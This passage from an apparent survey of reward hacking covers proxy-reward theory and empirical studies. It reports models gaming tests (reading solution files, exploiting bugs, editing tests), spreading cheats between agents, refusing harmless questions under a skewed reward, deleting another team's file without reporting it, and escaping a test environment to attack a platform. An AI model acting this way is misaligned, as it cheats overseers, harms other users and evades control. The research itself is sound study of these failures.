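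Leaving a quality out of the reward does little harm if that quality doesn't compete with the rewarded ones, or if gains in the rewarded qualities always make up for the loss in the omitted one. For example, rewarding revenue alone would do no harm if each unit of revenue were always worth as much as the well-being it displaced.

More labels don't help if labellers can't see the quality the reward omits. Someone comparing two lists of recommended videos can't tell how either would affect a community over a year. Far fewer labels from people who had followed the community for that year could help more.

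### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to make the agent hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the designers would need to protect attributes they haven't listed.

The other is to update the proxy regularly. At each update, the designers reward the attributes that are currently worth most per unit of resource. In the example, a little more attention to revenue is at first worth 4.9 times as much as the same attention to well-being, so they reward revenue. Once revenue and well-being both reach 7.1, extra attention to either is worth the same, and the designers should stop because that is the best possible state. The designers only need to know which attributes deserve more at the moment, not a complete formula for what people want, and people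 can often judge this by looking at the current state.

This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The agent must also be efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as necessary to raise a rewarded one. If the agent might destroy a lot of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

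With more than two attributes, updating the proxy may stop short of the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies fixes this. At each step, the designers reward only the attributes that are most and least valuable per unit of resource, and the agent holds all the others constant.

### More tools, more qualities to check

The number of qualities that matter could grow quickly as AI agents get more tools, such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that every tool adds at least one quality, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. A share *a* of the pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the output of one is suitable as input for the other. With T tools, the number of qualities is then at least

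T + a × T(T − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of T. Wang and Huang argue that evaluation can't keep up, because connecting a new tool takes a fixed amount of work, while testing it with all the existing tools takes more work each time. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T², the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. For example, let *a* be 0.1, and suppose the developers can afford two checks per tool:

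| Tools | Qualities | Checks available | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 20 | 100% |
| 100 | 595 | 200 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 2,000 | 4% |

If each check were a small reward model that needed 1,000 labels, covering all the qualities would take about 15,000 labels for 10 tools and 51 million for 1,000 tools.

The weakest assumption is that each interacting pair adds a quality that needs its own check. A single rule, such as "don't send private data to an outside service", covers thousands of pairs. If the 1,000 tools fall into 20 kinds, and what can go wrong between two tools depends only on their kinds, there are at most 210 kinds of interaction. Adding one quality per tool brings the total to at most 1,210 qualities, which 2,000 checks would cover.

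The share *a* may not stay constant either. If each tool interacts with only ten others no matter how many tools there are, there are six qualities per tool, and two checks per tool would always cover a third of them. Wang and Huang defend a constant share by comparing tools to the modules of a large program, but programmers deliberately limit which modules can interact.

A single check on the final result could also catch many failures at once. If an agent books a trip using six tools, the traveller can see whether the tickets are valid and the dates match. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator. This isn't convincing, because the true reward in their own model is also a single number, and an evaluator that reported it exactly would cause no distortion. The main difficulty with overall scores is that the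 evaluator may not notice every quality that matters, and some failures, such as a leaked passport number, don't show in the result.

### Low coverage and large losses

A low share of covered qualities doesn't by itself imply a large loss. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the evaluation drives its behaviour, as opposed to a real concern for what people want. If a quality is worth w to people and the evaluation gives it a weight of r, the agent acts as if it were worth

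λ × r + (1 − λ) × w if the evaluation covers it, or (1 − λ) × w if it doesn't

Wang and Huang prove that the agent will put too little effort into the uncovered qualities, or at best no more than it should.

Suppose two qualities matter equally, each rises with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with r equal to w. If λ is 0.8, the agent puts 96% of its effort into the covered quality, and people get 17% less value than they could have. If λ is 0.5, the split is 80 to 20 and the loss is 5%. So an incomplete reward does much less damage if other training has also taught the agent to pursue what the reward leaves out.

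Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as the number of tools grows. In their model, this depends on how the weight of each check changes. With λ at 0.8 and equally important qualities, the loss relative to the best division of effort is as follows:

| Tools | Loss if each check keeps the same weight | Loss if the checks' total weight keeps pace with the number of qualities |
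|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 22% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 76% |

In the middle column, the loss eventually shrinks because the checks influence less and less of what the agent does. An agent with no checks would divide its effort perfectly in this model, since only its concern for what people want would be left. The last column is probably closer to reinforcement learning, where the score drives all of training even if it reflects only a few qualities.

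Wang and Huang suggest that future work test their prediction by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover. They also acknowledge that effort on a covered quality can improve an uncovered one, which reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. For example, careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

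The opposite approach is to look for proxies that are safe however hard an agent optimises them, because they never reverse the true reward's ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues call these proxies unhackable. In their example of a cleaning robot, the proxy could safely leave out the kitchen.

A proxy can also leave out small differences in value and still be unhackable. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room a 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, and the owner prefers the reverse.

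However, these examples assume that the robot always follows a definite plan. Suppose it can also choose at random, and go back to the proxy that leaves out the kitchen when every room is worth 1. Compare two policies:

- One cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else. Its proxy reward and true reward are both 0.6.
- The other always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time. Its proxy reward is 0.5 and its true reward is 1.5.

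A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can use any random policy, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or rates them all the same. This is because two rewards that differ at all in how much one improvement is worth compared with another will rank some mixtures of policies in opposite orders. The result still holds if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, some useful unhackable proxy exists.

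A language model assigns probabilities to its responses, so the strict result applies to it. More labels can reduce the disagreements, but no finite number of noisy labels will remove them all. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to find a policy in a controlled setting and testing that policy before deploying it.

This standard is arguably too strict, as they say themselves. A reversed pair counts even if the difference in true reward is tiny or training would never find the better policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes isn't going to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would give no credit for doing so. A hackable proxy may therefore never cause any trouble, though it lacks the guarantee of safety that an unhackable one provides.

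### Where optimisation runs into a wall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that total rises fastest. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, because an agent can't, for example, be in two places at once.

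The difference between the proxy and the true reward is then the angle between their directions. If that angle is less than 90° and training starts inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually, the policy reaches a face of the solid. From there, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along the face, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose the policies lie on a flat map. The true reward rises fastest to the north, and the proxy rises fastest 60° east of north. Each step in the proxy's direction raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. The policy then hits a wall that runs 20° south of east. Each step along the wall raises the proxy by 0.64 but lowers the true reward by 0.34.

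To test how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 experiments in small simulated worlds, including grids, random networks of up to 512 situations and branching trees. They blended randomly generated pairs of rewards to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they built the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't give the risk for a language model, but it shows that a decline is neither universal nor rare.

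### Stopping at the wall

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most θ. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could be moving at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward's direction. Above 90°, the true reward falls. So training should stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (the largest possible gain per unit of distance)

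On the map, θ is 60° and its sine is 0.87. The gain of 1 per step satisfies the rule until the policy reaches the wall, where the gain drops to 0.64 and training stops.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of the world. It loses reward because it stops when going further could lower any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If the true reward on the map rose fastest 60° to the other side of the proxy's direction, sliding along the wall would raise it by 0.98 per step. The angle is the same in both cases, so the rule stops in both.

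Labels help by reducing θ. If θ were 10° instead of 60°, the threshold would drop from 0.87 to 0.17, and training could safely continue along the wall because no possible true reward would decrease there. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

The rule would be hard to apply to a language model. The angle depends on every situation and response, including those that nobody has labelled, so a small error on the labelled data doesn't guarantee a small angle. Measuring the distance between two policies also takes a lot of computation and is inaccurate when there are so many possible responses.

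### Proxies that are accurate near the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* uses a weaker and more realistic condition, requiring only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the reference policy's behavior. For example, a designer who wants to reduce traffic jams might reward average speed, because higher speeds usually go with shorter journeys when people drive normally.

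In a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's slip roads. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars stuck behind them on the slip roads waited indefinitely, and total journey time was 25 times what it was under the reference policy. Higher average speed had correlated with shorter journey times among drivers who hardly ever stop on slip roads.

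The main theorem of *Correlated Proxies* bounds the gain in true reward from below. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-square divergence between the new policy's behaviour and the reference policy's. The guarantee is useful only while the proxy gain exceeds the square-root term. For a policy that keeps the highest-scoring responses, and normally distributed scores, this requires the following correlations:

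| Share of responses kept | Proxy gain | √χ² | Correlation needed to guarantee a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1/10 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| 1/1,000 | 3.37 | 31.6 | 0.994 |

With independent normal noise, by contrast, any positive correlation guarantees a gain, however few responses the policy keeps. When the noise is as large as the signal, the correlation is 0.71 and half the proxy gain is real. The theorem must hold even when all the errors fall on the responses the policy keeps, and we can't tell from the correlation whether they do.

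This difference greatly affects how many labels a team needs. Suppose the reward model now has a correlation of 0.71, and all its errors come from having too few labels. Reaching a correlation of 0.994 would take about 87 times as many labels. A team that knew its errors were independent noise could be sure of a gain without collecting more labels.

### A different penalty

The theorem suggests penalising √χ² instead of the KL divergence. When a response becomes 1,000 times as likely as before, each use of it contributes 6.9 to the KL divergence but about 1,000 to χ², so a χ² penalty discourages very unusual responses much more strongly.

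It also suggests comparing the situations policies reach, as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

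The experiments used the reference policy's true reward as a baseline. Higher numbers are better, and the last column gives the best result from any of the penalties:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
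| Chatbot, with a gold reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimising a proxy without a penalty was much worse than not optimising at all, even though every proxy correlated with the true reward at the start. The best penalty recovered most of what training on the true reward achieved for glucose control (−43.4), but much less of what it achieved for the pandemic (−2.65). On the chatbot task, the χ² penalty beat the usual KL penalty by less than the KL results varied between training runs.

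These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. A team without the true reward would have to estimate r or guess. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any policy will beat the reference policy. If the lower bound never rises above zero, the safe choice is to keep the reference policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that beating the reference policy is a less strict standard than unhackability. But it is usually more useful to a team deciding whether to deploy a newly trained system.

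| Kind of error | Effect of more optimisation on the true reward | Do more labels help? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise with light tails | Keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy | Yes, if the noise comes from having too few |
| Independent noise with heavy tails | Can fall back to its starting level | Only if they remove the largest errors |
| Larger errors on worse responses | Rises, then falls | Yes, but the fall may only come later |
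| An omitted quality | Often rises, then falls as the quality nears its minimum | Only if labellers can see and judge the quality |
| Wrong weights on the right qualities | Rises until a limit forces a trade-off, then may fall | Yes, unless the labellers share the bias |
| Accuracy only near the reference policy | Can collapse far from the reference policy | Mainly if they cover the new policy's behaviour |

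## What imperfect rewards have done to trained models

An error in the reward does harm only if the trained system finds it, so the damage depends on the system as well as the reward. The error can be in a reward model trained on labels, in a hand-written scoring rule, or in the environment, such as when an agent can open the answer file. Labels directly correct only a learned reward, so more of them would have prevented only some of the failures below. Here, a complex task means one that is hard for the system to do.

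### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt to measure how reward hacking changes as agents improve. They used four simulations: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these simulations, each paired with a true reward. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy, and the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

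| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as policies grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No |
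| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

In *Correlated Proxies*, using average speed as the proxy led to blocked slip roads. In the earlier experiments, small policies let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but policies above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road. A team that tested only small policies and extrapolated the trend would not have predicted this change.

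The true reward also fell for reasons other than larger networks. One of the Riverraid proxies did no damage as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. Finer control of the cars and more testing for COVID also lowered the true reward, even though the proxy reward hardly changed in either case. Checking the correlation between the two rewards wouldn't have helped much, because it was positive in most of the cases where the true reward fell.

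In all nine cases, the researchers had written the faulty reward formula by hand, and human labels could probably have prevented some of the damage. Anyone who watched a car sit on a slip road would give that run a low rating. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, human feedback corrected the rewards for three of these simulations. But people would have to label the large policies' behaviour, because if small policies never stop their cars, labels on their runs give little information about how stopping should be rewarded.

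In the other two simulations, labellers would also need information that isn't visible in a recording. The larger COVID policy imposed restrictions early, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy looks excellent to anyone who ignores the political damage. The larger glucose policy reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than the policy saved. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. A doctor might still prefer this treatment even if a patient who has to pay for it doesn't. In that case, more labels from doctors alone would make the reward model worse at predicting what such patients want.

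One failure in Riverraid came from a bug in the environment, which some agents found. The bug froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so these agents earned a high reward for staying alive without shooting. The sensible remedy is to fix the bug.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had approved. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on a traffic task and 45% on the COVID task. Another scored 88% on the COVID task and 57% on a different traffic task. A team that didn't already know the flaw couldn't have known which detector to trust.

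Learned rewards had failed in similar ways before. Pan and colleagues mention a Pong agent, trained by Christiano and colleagues, that learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. They also cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on three other Atari games using a reward model they had stopped updating. The agents ended up with high predicted scores and low actual ones. More labels are the natural remedy, provided that people label the new behaviour.

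### Higher rewards with little improvement

The mildest harm from a bad reward is wasted training. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts, using a reward that checked only the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. With that gain, a model that started at 50% accuracy would finish at about 55%.

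The figure of 4.7 depends on where the reward scale starts, so it shouldn't be taken too literally. Still, accuracy rose by only 0.17 for each unit of extra reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 when the reward also took the right answer into account. As training went on, an AI judge's ratings of the responses fell even though accuracy rose slightly. The fall was smaller than in a safety task from the same study, but a team watching only the reward would have missed it.

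The fault was in a hand-written check, and labels would have been an expensive way to correct it. Questions about charts have known answers, so a program can compare the model's answers with them.

### Needless refusals

Yao and colleagues found more serious damage on a safety task. The model saw an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the response was a refusal:

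| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

Suppose a model can't tell whether a question is risky or harmless, and the chance that it is risky is p. Refusing earns 6 points more than answering if the question is risky, and 3 points less if it is harmless, so refusing scores higher on average whenever p is above one third. On ambiguous questions, refusing always scores higher on average. The researchers chose these numbers to find out how far training would lead the model to exploit the imbalance.

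They compared this with two better-informed rewards. One gave less weight to the points above, stopped favouring refusals on ambiguous questions, and added up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer. An answer that used a quarter of those words got half the bonus. The other reward also gave credit for naming objects in the picture, and took points off for words that were in neither the reference answer nor a list of those objects.

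A separate model with 235 billion parameters then judged the responses. It counted a response as hacking if, for example, it refused a harmless question or ignored the picture. These are the rates on clearly risky or clearly harmless questions:

| Size of the trained model | Refusals only | With reference words | With reference words and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
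| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Including information about the right answer in the reward helped at every model size. With the refusal-only reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses lower than the model's earlier responses, from before reinforcement learning. With the reference words, that share fell to 26.4%. The average rating now rose, but between 26% and 42% of responses still got worse, depending on model size.

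Rewarding responses for naming objects seems to have made results slightly worse. A response can mention the knife in a photograph without using it to judge whether the question is risky. The differences are only two or three percentage points, and with 320 test questions, each rate is uncertain by about two points. But the rate rose at all four sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

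On the chart task, the researchers replaced the word-matching with an AI judge that looked at the picture, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra information in a reward helps only if the check on it is reliable. That is plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because the task changed along with the check. The same model also served as the judge in training and measured the hacking, so the trained model may just have learned to give answers that this judge rates well.

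The same error in the reward can also lead to more or less hacking depending on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took away a point for almost anything else. At 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate was about 46% with one common algorithm and 67% or more with another.

Larger models hacked less on the safety task but more in the traffic simulation. On the safety task, a likely reason is that refusing is easy for a model of any size, while telling risky questions from harmless ones takes some ability, and a large model has enough of it to earn the reward properly. In the traffic simulation, only the small policies behaved acceptably, perhaps because they couldn't find the exploit. If so, extra capability reduces the damage when the task is harder than the exploit, and increases it when the exploit is harder to find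 than an acceptable solution.

None of these rewards used human labels, and the reference answers came from another AI model. Labels would probably have helped, because people can easily see that refusing a harmless question is unhelpful. The simpler version of the training set had only 649 questions, so a small team could have read a response to every one. Ambiguous questions would have been harder to label, because people would disagree about some of them. Adding these questions raised the hacking rate under every reward, typically by three to six points.

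### Harder tasks and more cheating

An exploit becomes relatively more attractive when a task is too hard to do properly. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting exploits in text-based games played by language models. Each model could make moves and also open files on a simulated computer. One file contained the solution. Another contained the game's source code, which had an exploitable bug, such as a missing check that let the model place a large disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi. A program recorded every use of either exploit, so nobody had to judge whether a model had cheated.

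The researchers tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 750 runs. They made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle harder by shuffling it more. For most models and games, cheating became more common with each increase in difficulty. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of any single rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points. The evidence is therefore the upward pattern repeated across most models and games.

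A simple calculation shows why training might produce this pattern. Suppose cheating always wins, and winning earns a reward of 1. On average, cheating then earns 0.1 more than honest play if honest play wins 90% of the time, and 0.9 more if honest play wins 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour cheating much more strongly when honest play rarely wins. Roth and colleagues didn't train the models, so their experiment can't show whether this is how the models came to cheat.

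All five models cheated less when told to follow the rules, and even less when explicitly forbidden to hack, but cheating didn't disappear. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less after this threat.

In a larger comparison of 12 models across 21 games, average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A single model's rate could also vary widely by type of cheating. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with the opponent's input in only 5.7%. A model that passes a test for one kind of cheating may therefore fail a test for another.

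Some of this behaviour may have been innocent. The standard Wordle prompt didn't forbid reading other files, and a model might open one out of curiosity. Roth and colleagues argue that most cases were deliberate, because models sometimes acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them and usually repeated an exploit once they had found it.

The experiment measures behaviour in environments that make cheating possible, not how many labels a task needs. The fault was in the environment, and more labels on the final answers wouldn't have corrected it, because a word copied from a file looks the same as one the model worked out. To catch the copying, people would have to read the whole record of the game, and removing the file would be less work. Still, the results suggest that a flaw that does little harm on easy tasks may do much more on hard ones, even if the number of labels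 needed stays the same.

### Cheating that carries over

Exploiting a loophole in one task can affect how a model behaves in later ones. In another experiment, Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first read the solution file, but after that they almost always cheated again.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating also spreads between agents. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and automated tests checked the work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated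 after seeing that a teammate's cheat had succeeded.

Catching the cheat did little to prevent more cheating. In experiments that changed only the record's description of the cheat, most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected. In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

The habit also carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A loophole can therefore do much more harm in a large group of agents than would be expected from tests on single agents.

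This happened without any further training, so an operator could presumably limit the spread by removing cheats from the shared record before other agents see them. A habit learned in training is harder to remove, because it is stored in the model's weights and is present wherever the model is used. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic research published in August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

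In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues propose that a model rewarded for taking shortcuts may learn that satisfying the evaluator is a separate problem from doing the task. That lesson applies to any task with an evaluator, so this hypothesis would explain why a model that learned to fool software tests might later mislead a person.

The agents in Vaid's study exploited automated tests. Human reviewers could have caught cheats before they entered the record, but the study doesn't estimate how many labels would have prevented the cheating. It also doesn't show that negative labels fail in training, because an agent that reads about a rejected cheat gets a new idea along with the warning, whereas a low reward in training makes the cheat less likely.

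### Cheating rates in late 2026

Developers have known for some time that their models cheat. Roth and colleagues write that the evaluation group METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected values directly or by editing the tests.

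The UK government's AI Security Institute has since found cheating in every model it tested for such behavior. It counted any shortcut that went outside the task or broke an explicit rule. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates on cybersecurity tasks included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, in 475 runs each. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and that its researchers suspect training methods are the cause instead. When users challenged the models, the models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time.

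The broadest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
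| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be noise, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models from the same company also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training capable agents therefore doesn't have to produce frequent cheating, although a low rate could partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

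The tracker doesn't show why the better models cheat less. Their developers may have used more human labels, closed loopholes in their training environments, or changed the instructions. The rates also don't directly measure harm, because some cheats are trivial shortcuts and others destroy somebody's work.

In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. This is a small, practical example of a reward omitting something people care about. More labels would help only if the labellers knew that the other team needed the file. Someone who saw only the free space before and after would have rated the agent highly.

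In the worst known case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. The weaknesses were in the environment and in an automatic scorer. Labeling the agents' answers would not have kept them inside the test environment, though people reviewing their actions during the test might have stopped them sooner.

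## Reducing the number of human labels needed

As AI agents take on longer work, people need more time to check each result, so developers have good reason to look for ways to use fewer labels. Some methods seem to save many labels, but each introduces its own errors, and few experiments show the effects of those errors under heavy optimisation. In this section, a more complex task is one that is harder to do or judge, or that requires more specialised knowledge.

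### Whether better models need fewer labels

In 2022 Jacob Hilton, who worked with Gao on the overoptimisation experiments, listed arguments for needing more labels or fewer. The simplest argument for needing fewer is that large pretrained models learn from fewer examples than small ones. At the rates Stiennon and colleagues measured on summaries, a reward model twice as large could reach the same accuracy with about a third as many labels.

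Hilton also suggested that a capable model could do most of the judging itself. In the extreme case, it would learn from unlabelled data how people evaluate things, then need only a handful of labels to make the result of that evaluation its goal. So few labels could be enough because "do what people intend" is a very short instruction, provided the model understands exactly what it means. Like other proposals to give a model aims it already understands, this one depends on the model's understanding staying accurate while training optimises for it.

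On the other hand, a reward carries very little information, and reinforcement learning from scratch takes tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master simple video games. In reward learning, the reward model provides nearly all of those rewards, so the number of human labels needed can be far smaller than these sample counts. Scaling laws for models trained from scratch also imply that even an infinitely large model needs some minimum amount of data, but nobody knows how low that minimum is for a pretrained model.

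Explaining the evaluation process to a model may also make it better at exploiting that process, but a capable model would probably infer the details even if developers withheld them.

Hilton's last argument is that as models improve, people will give them harder and more specialised tasks, which need more specific guidance than "do what people intend". This could cancel the savings from larger models. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, three times as many features need three times as many labels. So if each doubling of model size led people to set tasks with three times as many features, the number of labels needed would stay about the same.

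One commenter thought a few hundred hours of human feedback was a good target, since unlabelled data could replace much of the labelled data and developers are more likely to adopt an inexpensive safety measure. The commenter had earlier said that anything up to 100 times the amount used in RLHF was reasonable. Hilton pointed out that these figures were far apart, because RLHF projects at the time used thousands of hours, and 100 times that is hundreds of thousands. He also thought developers would probably accept a cost of more than 1% of their total training budget, because they don't want to die, and that this would pay for more than a hundredfold increase. The commenter admitted to relying on intuition.

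Hours of labelling are also a poor measure of how much a model can learn, because the number of labels depends on how long each comparison takes. In 300 hours, people would produce about 330,000 labels at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' Atari labellers, but only 1,800 if each comparison took ten minutes.

### Asking where the reward model is unsure

Many comparisons provide a reward model with almost no information. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. It hardly matters whether a person prefers the response "Positive." or "Positive sentiment.", but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is much more useful.

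A method developed at Google DeepMind chooses which pairs of responses to label. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, a hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict how likely people are to prefer one response to the other. The method then selects for labeling the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

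Choosing comparisons by the variance between the networks' predictions is different from choosing those where the average prediction is close to 50%. If all the networks predict 50%, they all predict that people are evenly divided, and the variance is zero. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but at least half the networks must be badly wrong, and a label helps show which.

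After every 64 labels, the method updates both the reward model and the policy, so the next labels are on the updated policy's responses. The usual approach is to collect all the labels on the starting policy's responses and then train. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of 200,000 labels collected in the usual way. Updating continuously but choosing pairs at random also did much better than the usual approach, so part of the reduction comes from the fresh responses alone.

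They also project that a million labels would match a billion collected in the usual way, a thousandfold saving. Unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured, this projection extrapolates the fixed-dataset curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tried.

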